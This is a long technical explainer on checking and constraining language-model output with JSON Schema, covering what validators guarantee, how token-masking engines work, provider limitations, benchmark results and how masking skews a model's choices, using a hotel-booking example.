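# Output schemas and feasibility validators for language models: what they guarantee and what they miss

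## What can be checked in a model's output, and what a JSON Schema can say

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Both people and other programs read this text, but free prose is of little use to a program. A hotel's booking system, for example, needs the arrival date in its own field and in a fixed notation. So developers ask the model for JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text notation for data made of objects, arrays, strings, numbers, true/false values and null. They declare the fields they expect in a schema, usually written in JSON Schema, a standard language for specifying which fields, types and values a JSON object may have. A deterministic program called a validator then accepts or rejects the output by fixed rules. Some validators test only the schema. Others, called feasibility checks, test the output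 against domain rules, reference data or a simulator to see whether anyone could carry it out.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) lists the main uses of structured output: extracting fields from documents for data entry, function calling (the model supplies arguments to ordinary code) and multi-step workflows in which a model takes actions. In each of these, a missing brace or a renamed field can stop the program that reads the output. The company .txt, which sells software that prevents such errors, writes in *How JSON Schema makes LLM output reliable* (2025) that teams adding models to older systems spend up to half their time getting the output into the expected format. A vendor's interviews are weak evidence for that figure, but the complaint is common, and OpenAI also describes developers using prompts, open-source tools and repeated requests to work around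 the problem.

Models have since become better at following the required format. In 2024 OpenAI's older model gpt-4-0613 scored below 40% on the company's own test of complex schemas. Two years later *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found a median schema compliance of 97.5% across 21 models working from text. It also found that models with more than 97% compliance still got between 17% and 31% of the individual values wrong. An output can evidently pass one kind of check and fail another, so it matters what each check tests.

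### A hotel booking

Suppose a customer sends a travel desk this email:

> Please book a hotel for two of us in Leeds, 14 to 17 May, no more than £600 in total.

A model reads it, picks a hotel from the desk's catalogue and returns a record:

```json
{
  "hotel_id": "H12",
  "check_in": "2027-05-14",
  "check_out": "2027-05-17",
  "guests": 2,
  "total_gbp": 540,
  "step_free_access": false,
  "evidence_quote": "a hotel for two of us in Leeds, 14 to 17 May"
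}
```

Hotel H12 is in Leeds and charges £180 a night for a double room, so three nights cost £540, which is within the customer's limit. The year comes from the date the customer sent the email. The field `step_free_access` records whether the guests need a step-free route to their room. The travel desk requires true or false there, but the email does not mention access. The last field holds a passage from the email as evidence for the other fields.

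### Five properties of an output

An output like this one can have five separate properties: it parses, it fits the schema, it is feasible, its source supports it, and it is true. People who use "valid" for all five tend to expect a check to establish more than it does.

An output parses if a standard JSON reader can turn the text into a data structure. A booking with `"guests": "two"` parses, but a schema that requires a whole number will reject it. OpenAI's earlier "JSON mode", introduced in 2023, made valid JSON more reliable but did not guarantee that the output would match a particular schema. Most current models rarely produce unparseable text. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, 19 of 21 models did so for fewer than 2% of records, although GPT-OSS 20B did so for 659 out of 5,000.

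An output is schema-valid if it parses and satisfies every rule the schema declares. Swapping the two dates in the booking would have the guests arrive on 17 May and leave on 14 May. Both fields would still hold strings in the right notation, so the record would still be schema-valid, but no hotel could honour it. The same is true of a booking with the `hotel_id` "H99" if the catalogue contains no such hotel. Schema-valid output can still often be wrong. Among the ordering agents in *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), the small model Gemma-2-2B produced schema-valid objects every time in schema mode but scored 2.0% on the study's measure of semantic success. The strongest model in the study, also at 100% schema validity, scored 81.3%.

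A booking is feasible if somebody could carry it out, given the catalogue, the prices and the free rooms. Suppose `step_free_access` is changed to true and H12 has a step-free double room available at the same price. The booking would be feasible, but the source would not support the value, because nothing in the email gives a reason for it. The original value, false, is also unsupported. The customer did not say whether they needed step-free access, and the schema allowed no answer other than true or false.

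Finally, a record can be supported by its source and still be false. If the customer's conference runs from 14 to 17 June but the customer typed the wrong month, the record can match the email and include a genuine quotation from it, yet have the wrong dates. Comparing the record with the email can't reveal this error, so somebody has to ask the customer or look up the conference.

An output can satisfy one of the five without satisfying all the earlier ones. The unsupported `false` in `step_free_access` is quite likely correct, since most travellers do not need step-free rooms. A record with `"guests": "2"` has the right content but fails the schema because the value is a string instead of a number. *The Structured Output Benchmark* classifies such errors separately, as type mismatches. Neither passing nor failing the schema therefore proves whether the content is right.

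### The schema language

The JSON Schema project's *Specification* page lists 2020-12 as the current version. *JSON Schema and IETF* (2026) explains that every published version of this widely used language has been an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and that none has become a numbered IETF standard, though the project intends them for production use. An IETF working group is now working on the language. Its text, *JSON Schema* by Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), is so far little more than an edit of 2020-12, and its editors warn implementers not to adopt it yet.

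The same draft gives the clearest account of what a schema is: a description of a set. Some JSON values belong to the set and the rest do not, and the validator's whole job is to test membership. At the extremes, the schema `true` describes the set of all JSON values and the schema `false` describes the empty set. A schema for the booking sits somewhere between:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
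    "hotel_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^H[0-9]+$" },
    "check_in": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
    "check_out": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
    "guests": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
    "total_gbp": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 },
    "step_free_access": { "type": "boolean" },
    "evidence_quote": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 }
  },
  "required": ["hotel_id", "check_in", "check_out", "guests",
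               "total_gbp", "step_free_access", "evidence_quote"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

In production, a schema should begin with a `$schema` line naming the language version. The JSON Schema project acknowledges in *Moving Toward a Stable Spec* (2025) that a schema written for the 2019-09 version could validate completely differently under the 2020-12 rules.

*JSON Schema Validation* by Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2022) defines most of the keywords used here. Each keyword has an exact rule, but several rules are looser than the keywords' names suggest.

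| Keyword | What the validator tests | What schema authors may not expect |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | The value has the named type | `integer` matches any number with a zero fractional part, so 2.0 guests pass |
| `required` | Each listed field name is present | It tests presence only, and without it every field is optional |
| `enum` | The value equals one of a fixed list | Equality is exact: "h12" fails if the list holds "H12" |
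| `minimum` | A number is at or above the limit | It has no effect on other types: without a `type`, the string "none" passes |
| `pattern` | A regular expression matches the string | The match may fall anywhere: without `^` and `$`, "H12 or H13" passes |
| `additionalProperties` | Fields that the schema does not list | Without it, any extra field passes |

The case in the last row causes the most unnoticed errors. *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2023) gives a schema for trees whose nodes have two optional fields, `data` and `children`. It accepts an object whose fields are `daat` and `hcilreden`, because an open schema treats misspelt names as extra fields and doesn't check them. In the booking, misspelling any current field would at least cause an error, because a required name would be missing. But if the travel desk allows extra fields again and adds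 an optional field `late_arrival`, a record with `"late_arival": true` passes, and the hotel may lock its front door at eleven before the guest arrives.

Closing an object with `"additionalProperties": false` can cause problems when schemas are combined, as the project explains in its guide to the *object* type. The setting forbids any property not listed in the same schema object. If another team extends the closed booking schema through `allOf`, which requires a record to satisfy several schemas at once, and makes `loyalty_number` a required field, no record can pass, because the original schema forbids the field that the extension requires. A newer keyword, `unevaluatedProperties`, avoids this by also taking account of properties that the combined schemas have already covered.

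JSON Schema distinguishes a null value from an absent field, but `step_free_access` can be neither. Leaving the field out breaks `required`, and writing null breaks `type`, so a valid record must contain true or false even if the customer did not say. A schema author can avoid this by allowing null. In an OpenAI example that extracts tasks from meeting notes, the due date has the type `["string", "null"]`, and the field's description explains that null means nobody specified a date. The type `["boolean", "null"]` would likewise let the booking model record that the customer did not say, though it might still guess.

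`format` is probably the keyword that misleads people most. The booking schema declares both dates with `"format": "date"`, but a validator that follows 2020-12 may still accept "next Friday", which would surprise most readers. Wright and colleagues define `format` as an annotation, a note attached to the value for the application's use. A validator may offer to enforce it, but that option must be off by default, and even when it is on, the validator may skip any format. Implementers may also support a stricter mode in which enforcement is compulsory, but it covers only syntax. For example, a validator is not expected to send a message to an email address to find out whether it exists. The project plans to make `format` validate by default in its next release, because users expect it to, but that release was still unpublished in July 2026. A schema author who needs a guarantee today can add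 a `pattern` for four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, which rejects "next Friday" but still accepts impossible dates such as "2027-99-99".

### What no keyword expresses

The rules so far each concern one value at a time, which JSON Schema handles well. It has no keyword for requiring that a booking's total equal the nightly rate times the number of nights, or that its check-out date fall after its check-in date. The project's introductory guide, *What is a schema?*, explains that a schema is data and cannot contain arbitrary code, so it cannot express some relationships between data elements. Under the specification, the validator evaluates each schema object independently at each place in the record, so it doesn't have to keep track of the rest.

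A JSON Schema can express some conditions across fields, as long as they depend only on which fields are present or on each field's value taken separately. Dusseault and colleagues show a schema that applies the Canadian postcode pattern only if the country is "Canada", and another that forbids an application from having both an approval date and a rejection date. A schema could even check the total price of a hotel stay this way, with a separate branch giving the correct total for each pair of dates. One hotel at a constant rate, with 365 possible arrival dates and stays of up to fourteen nights, would need 5,110 branches, and the schema's author would have to rewrite them all whenever the rate changed.

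A schema cannot check whether the record agrees with the email, for a different reason. The draft forbids a keyword to accept or reject on "third factors", meaning anything besides the schema and the input. The email, the catalogue and the number of free rooms at H12 tonight are all third factors. The draft allows that a separate scheme of "outside verification" could query external data, but places it beyond the scope of the language. This restriction is sensible because it ensures that the same record and schema give the same result on any conforming validator, today or in a year's time, which a check against a live database cannot guarantee.

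An application can add some outside facts to the check by generating a new schema for each request. For this email, it could write `"maximum": 600` under `total_gbp` and replace the `hotel_id` pattern with an `enum` of the Leeds hotels that have a room free. The validator would then reject a £640 booking or an invented hotel. But another program or model must first extract the £600 limit correctly from the email, and a hotel on the list may fill up before the booking goes through. According to the JSON Schema project's guide, any sufficiently complex data format will probably need two phases of validation, with the schema checking structure and a general-purpose programming language checking semantics.

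### The cost of validation

Theorists had shown that validation time for the older versions of JSON Schema grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the schema and the record. Attouche and colleagues found that validation in version 2020-12 is PSPACE-complete, even though the individual tests are local. This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists generally believe that such problems take more than polynomial time.

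The cause is the dynamic reference, `$dynamicRef`. An ordinary reference, `$ref`, points to a fixed piece of schema, so an author can define an address once and use it twice. A dynamic reference finds its target during validation, and the target depends on which schemas the validator has already passed through. This lets an author define an open tree, then write a second schema that forbids extra fields at every level of the tree without rewriting the original. It also means that the same piece of schema can have different meanings depending on how the validator reached it. The paper gives a method for replacing dynamic references with fixed ones, but the resulting schema can be exponentially larger than the original. If the number of dynamic references is bounded by a constant, validation stays polynomial, even with the newer versions' other innovation, the bookkeeping behind `unevaluatedProperties`.

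The theorem changes nothing for most people who check model outputs. The booking schema contains no references. More generally, Attouche and colleagues prove that validation time is polynomial in the size of the record when the schema is fixed, as it is for a travel desk that runs a million records through one schema. However, the bound includes a constant that depends on the schema and can be enormous. A service that accepts schemas from strangers should therefore set a time limit, since a hostile schema could make a validator run for a very long time on a tiny record. In the paper's experiments, many established validators took exponential time even on schemas without dynamic references, for which a polynomial algorithm exists. The choice of library may therefore matter more in practice than the complexity class. The paper describes its complexity results as foundational, with a practical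 relevance that may come later.

### Rules left out on purpose

A schema can also lack a rule that JSON Schema could easily express. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) publishes a JSON format for manifests in which researchers record the benchmark version, model, settings and cost of an evaluation. The format comes with about 230 lines of JSON Schema 2020-12 and a 90-line script that validates each manifest. The script catches a missing field, or text where the number of test problems should be. One of the recorded settings is the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its token choices and usually lies between 0 and 2. The script accepts a temperature of 999.

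They knew this and use that number as their example. They considered adding semantic checks but decided against it, because the line between an invalid value and an odd but possible one is "exactly the boundary that downstream readers should think about". Their written scoring guide also contains rules that the schema doesn't enforce. For example, it gives full credit only if a paper identifies its test environment by a digest, a fingerprint of the exact contents, because the owner of a name tag can later attach it to something else. A `pattern` could have tested for the form of a digest, but the schema tests field names and types, and people apply the scoring guide using their own judgement.

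This seems a reasonable choice for a document that researchers will read with some care, but a poor one for a booking that a program will execute without anyone reading it. The validator works correctly in both cases. It guarantees only that the output follows a specification, the complete set of rules it tests, and a temperature of 999 breaks none of the rules in this one. Anyone who relies on the word "OK" beside a file name needs to know which rules the validator tested, since the file name doesn't show them.

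## How token masking forces an output to fit a schema

Constrained decoding, also called token masking, applies a schema's rules while the model is generating its output, whereas a validator can only accept or reject a finished record. At each step, the decoder, the program that picks the next token from the model's predictions, blocks every token that could not lead to an output the schema allows. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports that this had become the dominant way to enforce structured output by January 2025.

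### The masking loop

Before generation starts, an engine translates the schema into a grammar (rules that define, character by character, which texts are allowed) or into an automaton (a machine that reads text and moves from state to state). The decoder then repeats these steps for each token:

1. Move the automaton over the text written so far to find its current state.
2. Work out which tokens in the vocabulary may follow. This list of yes and no answers is the mask.
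3. Run the model to get a score for every token.
4. Set the score of each blocked token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero.
5. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and sample a token.
6. Stop if the token is the end marker. Otherwise add it to the text and start again.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, give an exact definition of the second step. Let L be the set of allowed texts, V the vocabulary and x the text so far. Then

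```
allowed(x) = { v in V : some text y exists such that x + v + y is in L }
```

The decoder allows a token if at least one continuation, possibly empty, would complete the text so that it fits the schema. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) puts the same rule in terms of states. A state is live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and the decoder allows only tokens that lead to live states. It then divides the model's probability p(v) for each allowed token v by the total probability of all allowed tokens.

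Here is the loop on the first fields of the hotel booking, with a grammar that puts the fields in the schema's order, allows no spaces between symbols and enforces the date format.

| Written so far | Allowed next, for example | Blocked, for example |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `{` and `{"` | `Sure` and `[` |
| `{"hotel_id":"` | `H` and `H1` | `Leeds` and `h` |
| `{"hotel_id":"H` | `1` and `12` | `"` |
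| `{"hotel_id":"H12` | `3`, `"` and `",` | `A` and `"}` |
| `{"hotel_id":"H12","check_in":"` | `2027` and `14` | `next` and `May` |

In the second row, suppose the model gives `H` a probability of 0.45, `H1` 0.15 and `Leeds` 0.30, with the last 0.10 spread over other blocked tokens. The allowed tokens total 0.60, so rescaling gives `H` 0.75 and `H1` 0.25. The mask rules out "Leeds" as an identifier, but it still allows both H99 and H12.

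The token `",` in the fourth row spans two grammar symbols. Its quotation mark ends the hotel's identifier, and its comma separates that field from the next. Tokens come from common character sequences in text, so their boundaries often don't line up with those of grammar symbols. The decoder therefore has to check every character in a token. Here the quotation mark passes because the identifier already has a digit, and the comma passes because more fields must follow. The token `"}` fails at the brace because a booking with only a hotel is incomplete. At the end of the last field, the decoder allows `"}` and blocks `",`.

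The mask allows the token `14` in the last row because a date can begin with 14 if the year is, for example, 1427. A model that was about to write "14 May" can therefore output `14`, but it must then complete a year in the 1400s. Masking can distort the model's choices in this way even when every token fits the schema.

### Why nested records need a stack

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, and its only memory is which state it is in. That is enough for the booking, which has seven fields in a fixed order, because the state only needs to record how far the text has got.

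Suppose the travel desk puts the customer's contact details in an object inside the booking. The decoder must then keep track of what surrounds the object it is in. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the token `}}`. The first brace closes the inner object, but the second may close the outer one only if the outer object already has all its required fields. The parser keeps track with a stack, adding a return point when it enters an inner object and removing it when it leaves. An automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton.

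If nesting has a maximum depth, a finite automaton can use a separate state for each possible stack instead of keeping one. However, Cao and colleagues show that for g kinds of bracket nested up to d levels, the smallest complete automaton has 1 + (1 + g + g² + … + gᵈ) states. With two kinds of bracket, ten levels require 2,048 states and twenty require about 2.1 million. A recursive schema, such as a tree whose nodes contain further nodes, has no maximum depth, so no finite automaton can accept exactly the records that fit it.

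Field order causes a similar explosion. JSON Schema accepts an object's fields in any order, and a decoder that did the same would have to remember which fields the model had already written. For k required fields, an automaton needs at least 2ᵏ states, or 128 for the booking and more than a billion for a record with 30 fields. Cao and colleagues also prove that using an ordinary context-free grammar instead does not help, because the grammar grows exponentially too.

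OpenAI and Anthropic both fix the order of the keys in an output. OpenAI's outputs follow the order in the schema, and Anthropic's put required fields before optional ones. Their decoders therefore block some records that a JSON Schema validator would accept. The order rarely matters to a program that reads the record, but fixing it can affect the model's accuracy. When Cao and colleagues let DiffusionGemma write function arguments in any order, its accuracy on a function-calling benchmark rose from 37.27% to 81.56%. DiffusionGemma fills in many positions at once, so the gain may be much smaller for models that write from left to right.

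### From Outlines to the engines of 2026

Computing the mask is the slow part of the loop. A naive decoder would run the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step, which means about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3.

In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), the paper behind the Outlines library, Willard and Louf moved most of this work to before generation. They treated generation as moves between the states of a finite-state machine and built an index of the tokens allowed in each state, so the decoder only has to look up its current state. Building the index takes time, though. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Outlines took a median of 3.5 to 8 seconds to compile a schema, depending on the dataset, while the engines Guidance and llama.cpp took less than a tenth of a second because they do most of their work during generation.

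XGrammar (2024) uses a similar cache for grammars that need a stack. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on its successor, explains how the original works. At each position in the grammar, XGrammar sorts the vocabulary into tokens that always pass, tokens that always fail and tokens whose validity depends on the stack, such as `}}`. The engine needs to check only the last group during generation, and most tokens are not in it.

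This works well if a service uses the same schema repeatedly, but an AI agent may offer the model different tools with each request, and each tool has its own schema. *XGrammar-2* simulates this with 100 requests, each using tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No request could reuse another's whole compiled grammar. But with 100 tools per request, about 80% of the grammar's parts had already appeared. XGrammar-2 therefore caches the parts separately and builds many masks only when the decoder first needs them. On function-calling conversations, this cut compile time from more than 1,000 milliseconds to about 10, and complete function-calling runs were at most 6% slower than unconstrained ones.

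Yongmin Li and colleagues removed the search through the vocabulary. They prove that for any token, a finite automaton can recognise exactly the parser stacks that allow that token. Their engine combines these automata in advance, so it can compute the complete mask by reading the stack once. On JSON schemas with Llama 3's vocabulary, it took 2.3 microseconds per token, compared with 73 for LLGuidance (from the group behind Guidance) and about 26,000 for XGrammar.

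*XGrammar-2* ranks the two engines in the opposite order. It measured about 250 microseconds per token for LLGuidance in one tool-calling format and more than 1,000 in another, and found that XGrammar took little time per token. The two teams tested different workloads, and each found its own engine faster, so neither ranking is a substitute for measuring an engine on the schemas it will handle.

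Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the total slowdown from masking in two 8-billion-parameter models on the serving engine vLLM. Masking slowed them by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, while Verma had expected a factor of two or more. At the worst point, Qwen3-8B fell from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second. The test used one schema, and a more complicated one could slow the models more.

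Masking can even speed up generation. Once the model has written `"H12",` the only legal continuation is `"check_in":"`, and the engine can add those characters without running the model. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, Guidance used this shortcut to produce a token every 6 to 9 milliseconds, compared with 15 to 17 without a constraint. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports a newer engine for Apple hardware that wrote 31% of all tokens without running the model. The engine finished extraction tasks 1.18 to 1.28 times faster than LLGuidance on the same hardware.

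### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees that any output that reaches the end marker is a text the compiled grammar allows. The decoder adds a token only if some continuation could still turn the text into an allowed one, and it permits the end marker only when the text is already allowed.

The proof assumes an engine without bugs. Yongmin Li and colleagues left the engine SynCode out of their comparison because it rejected correct tokens too often. More importantly, the guarantee does not cover outputs that never finish, and it applies only to the grammar the engine compiled, which may not match the schema the developer wrote.

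An output may reach its length limit before it is complete. If it stops just after `"guests":`, every token has passed the mask but the record doesn't parse. OpenAI says that in its older JSON mode, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, since JSON permits any amount of whitespace between symbols.

The model may also refuse the request for safety reasons, and both companies let a refusal override the schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns that a refusal arrives with status code 200, the usual code for success, and that the customer still pays for the tokens. A program that calls either service should therefore check why generation stopped before parsing the text.

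### Where the providers' grammars differ from the schema

OpenAI and Anthropic each support only part of JSON Schema. The table shows what each supports, according to OpenAI's documentation as of August 2026 and Anthropic's as of October 2026.

| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| `minimum` and `maximum` | Supported | Not supported |
| `minLength` | Not on the list of supported keywords | Not supported |
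| `pattern` | Supported | Supported for simpler expressions |
| `"format": "date"` | Supported | Supported |
| `enum` | Up to 1,000 values across the schema | Supported, but capital letters may differ |
| Optional fields | None, though a required field may allow null | Up to 24 per request |
| Array length | `minItems` and `maxItems` | `minItems` of 0 or 1 only |
| Recursive schemas | Supported | Not supported |
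| Extra fields | The schema must forbid them | The schema must forbid them |

OpenAI's fine-tuned models support fewer keywords than the table shows. Both services return an error if a request contains an unsupported keyword, so a developer who sends the schema directly at least finds out.

The problem is harder to notice when a software kit changes the schema first. The booking schema requires at least one guest, a price of at least zero and a quotation of at least one character, but Anthropic's interface cannot enforce any of these limits. Most helpers in Anthropic's software kits remove such limits before sending the schema and add a note such as `{minimum: 1}` to the field's description for the model to read. The recommended Python helper then checks the response against the original limits. The TypeScript helper for plain JSON schemas also removes the limits but does not check the response.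 A developer who uses it could receive a booking for zero guests without an error, even though the schema in their code forbids it.

Anthropic's exception for `enum` is stranger, because the interface accepts the keyword but may not enforce it exactly. In the documentation's example, the list contains "Conversation topic 3" and the model returns "Conversation Topic 3". The response completes normally, with no warning. If the travel desk's schema listed "Double room" as a room type, the model might return "Double Room", which an ordinary validator would reject. Anthropic recommends ignoring capitalization when comparing these values. A short code such as "H12" is probably safer than a name, since the changes typically affect the first letter of a word after a space.

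Both providers also limit the size of a schema. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields and ten levels of nesting. Anthropic limits the features that make its compiled grammar grow fastest. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space. A request may contain at most 16 fields that allow several types, and allowing null in `step_free_access` counts toward this limit. A schema within all the published limits can still be too complex, and the interface stops compiling any schema after 180 seconds.

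A developer can catch most of these differences by running an ordinary JSON Schema validator on the output, with the original schema and format checks turned on. OpenAI lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" among the benefits of its service. That is reasonable advice when the response is complete and the service enforces the whole schema, but validation takes very little time compared with running the model, and it protects against an error in the engine or a change made by a helper.

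### How engines handle real schemas

*JSONSchemaBench* tested how much this matters. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from public code on GitHub and the rest from sources such as function definitions and configuration files for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers. They tested six frameworks: Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines, XGrammar and the services of OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

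JSONSchemaBench distinguishes three kinds of coverage. A framework has declared coverage of a schema if it processes the schema without rejecting it or crashing. It has empirical coverage if its outputs in the experiments comply with the schema. It has true coverage if it allows every valid output and blocks every invalid one. Sampling cannot establish true coverage, because a schema usually has infinitely many possible outputs. The compliance rate is the number of schemas with empirical coverage divided by the number with declared coverage, so it estimates how reliable a framework is once it has accepted a schema.

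The team tested the open-source frameworks with a one-billion-parameter model, generating one output per schema and allowing 40 seconds for compiling and another 40 for generation. The table shows the percentage of schemas each framework accepted, followed by the percentage for which it produced a compliant output. These figures are from January 2025.

| Framework | Function definitions | GitHub, 30 to 100 fields | Kubernetes | GitHub, 100 to 500 fields |
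|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without masking | 100 / 90 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 56 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 79 / 69 | 98 / 91 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 77 / 57 | 98 / 76 | 61 / 39 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 72 / 29 | 98 / 57 | 47 / 3 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 79 / 52 | 12 / 7 | 69 / 28 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 13 / 12 | 21 / 21 | 9 / 9 |
| Gemini | 86 / 86 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |

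OpenAI's service rejected most of the larger schemas but nearly always complied with those it accepted. Many real schemas leave fields optional or allow extra ones, and OpenAI's documented rules forbid both, which probably explains many of the rejections. The open-source engines accepted far more schemas but often failed on them. The failures in this table include timeouts as well as invalid outputs. Outlines scored poorly mainly because it timed out, which a developer would notice at once.

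Guidance had the best compliance rate of the open-source engines on every dataset. The project that develops Guidance also publishes the benchmark, and most of its authors worked at Microsoft, so an independent replication would be valuable. Two of the published compliance rates for Outlines don't match the paper's formula. For example, on the GitHub schemas with 10 to 30 fields, the formula gives 0.59 / 0.86 = 0.69, but the paper reports 0.83.

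Empirical coverage can also make a lax engine look better than it is, because the model may comply without any help, as even the small model did for 90% of the function definitions. Geng and colleagues therefore ran the open-source engines on the JSON Schema project's official test suite, which pairs schemas with examples of valid and invalid records in 45 categories. They call an engine over-constrained if it blocks a valid record and under-constrained if it lets an invalid one through.

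XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only 3 of the 45 categories but let invalid records through in 38. Guidance had compile errors in 25 categories and let invalid records through in just one. Guidance's pattern is much safer for a developer, since a compile error appears before the first request, while a missing rule may go unnoticed until the model breaks it. Over-constraint, which blocks valid records, is also hard to notice. It occurred in 16 categories with Outlines and 18 with llama.cpp, and it may stop a model from writing a correct answer it would otherwise have produced.

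The engines have since changed, and XGrammar has replaced its parser. Yongmin Li and colleagues tested newer versions on 1,000 schemas, and XGrammar, LLGuidance and two other engines, one of them their own, handled at least 99.6% of the examples correctly. But they first removed every schema that their conversion script could not translate faithfully, so the result shows only that these engines work well on schemas that are easy to translate. Cao and colleagues found that masking made every output valid on schemas from *JSONSchemaBench*, compared with 55% to 74% without it, but they counted only the schemas that both their engine and a rival completed.

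## Whether the constraint changes the answer

An engine can enforce a schema perfectly and still change the model's answer, as when the mask on the date field turned "14 May" into a year in the 1400s. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how much this reduces accuracy, largely because they compare the masked output with different baselines.

### The distribution that masking samples from

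A language model gives each text x a probability p(x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let L be the set of texts that fit the schema. An ideal constraint would keep the model's relative preferences among those texts and drop everything else:

```
target(x) = p(x) / (sum of p(y) over all y in L)     for x in L
```

Masking rescales at every token instead. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step on the way to x, then

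```
masked(x) = p(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Zₙ)              for x in L
```

Masking divides each valid text's probability by a product that depends on the text's path, whereas the target distribution divides every valid text's probability by the same number. Masking therefore favours texts for which it blocks many tokens along the path.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five bits. The grammar allows 00000, or a 1 followed by any four bits, which makes 17 valid strings. The model chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability at every bit, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32, and the target gives each valid string 1/17. Under masking, the first bit may be either 0 or 1, and the model writes 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask blocks every 1, so 00000 has probability 1/2 instead of 1/17. The formula gives the same result, since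 Z is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, and 1/32 divided by their product, 1/16, is 1/2. Each of the other sixteen valid strings has probability 1/32, about half its target.

The same can happen to the hotel booking. Suppose the schema lists only the Leeds hotels with a free room, H12 and H31. The model gives H34, which is full, a probability of 0.5, H12 0.4 and H31 0.1. If the first token is either `H1` or `H3`, the mask allows both, and `H3` has a probability of 0.6 because it begins both H34 and H31. After `H3`, the mask blocks the 4, which leaves only H31. The travel desk therefore books H31 60% of the time, although the model gave H12 four times the probability of H31.

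*AdapTrack* (Li, Li et al., 2025) gives a real case from code completion, in which a programmer needs the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0. The model assigned a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer offers, 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which computes something else. With masking, `matrix_power` rose to 57.70%, because the mask blocked `rank` only after the model had written `matrix_`, when it could no longer choose `linalg.matrix_rank`.

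### Repairing the distribution

Bayes' rule gives the ideal correction. After a text x, the target probability of the next token v is proportional to

```
p(v | x) × c(x + v)
```

where c is the chance that the model, continuing without a mask, would finish with a valid text. In the five-bit example c is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. Multiplying each by 1/2 and rescaling gives 1/17 and 16/17, as it should. Masking in effect treats c as 1 whenever it is above zero. Nobody can compute c exactly for a realistic grammar, because it sums over every possible continuation, so the repairs either estimate it or find a way around it.

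Rejection sampling is the simplest way to sample from exactly the target distribution. The program generates without a mask and discards outputs until one is valid, which can take a long time. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for test files for the database engine SQLite, and only 2 of 500 fitted the required grammar. ASAp (Park and colleagues, 2024) saves some of this work by recording dead ends and lowering the probability of the prefixes that lead to them. Its output approaches the target distribution, but this may take thousands of samples.

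Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which starts from one masked output and revises it step by step. At each step the sampler cuts the current text w at a random point, or discards it entirely, and writes a new ending under the mask. It accepts the result w′ with probability

```
min(1,  p(w′) q(w | w′) / (p(w) q(w′ | w)))
```

where q(w′ | w) is the chance of proposing w′ from w. The impossible sum over all valid texts would appear both above and below the line, so it cancels. If the sampler proposes a completely new masked string each time in the five-bit example, it always accepts a move from 00000 to a string starting with 1, but accepts the move back only one time in sixteen. In the long run that brings 00000 down to 1/17.

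Ten steps of the sampler cut the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output distribution is from the target, by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with masking, but required up to ten further generations per output. The samples were also better starting inputs for a program that searches SQLite for bugs, which reached 33.7% of the code's branches with them and 28.3% with masked samples. However, the program reached slightly fewer branches with samples from the sampler variants that came closest to the target than with samples from the other variants.

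AdapTrack, Li and colleagues' method, backtracks when a blocked token shows that an earlier one was a bad choice. After the mask rules out `matrix_rank`, the corrected probability of `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the method keeps `matrix` only about 0.9% of the time and otherwise picks another token. It improved accuracy over plain masking by up to 39% on library calls from real code and by up to 8% on HumanEval, a general programming benchmark.

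SHIM, the method in *The Parser Already Knows*, learns an estimate of c in advance. Özgü and colleagues draw 1,000 outputs from the model without a mask and label each one valid or invalid. They fit a small model that predicts the label from the parser's state, the progress through the current grammar symbol, and the next token. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction. The output stays valid because SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask allows.

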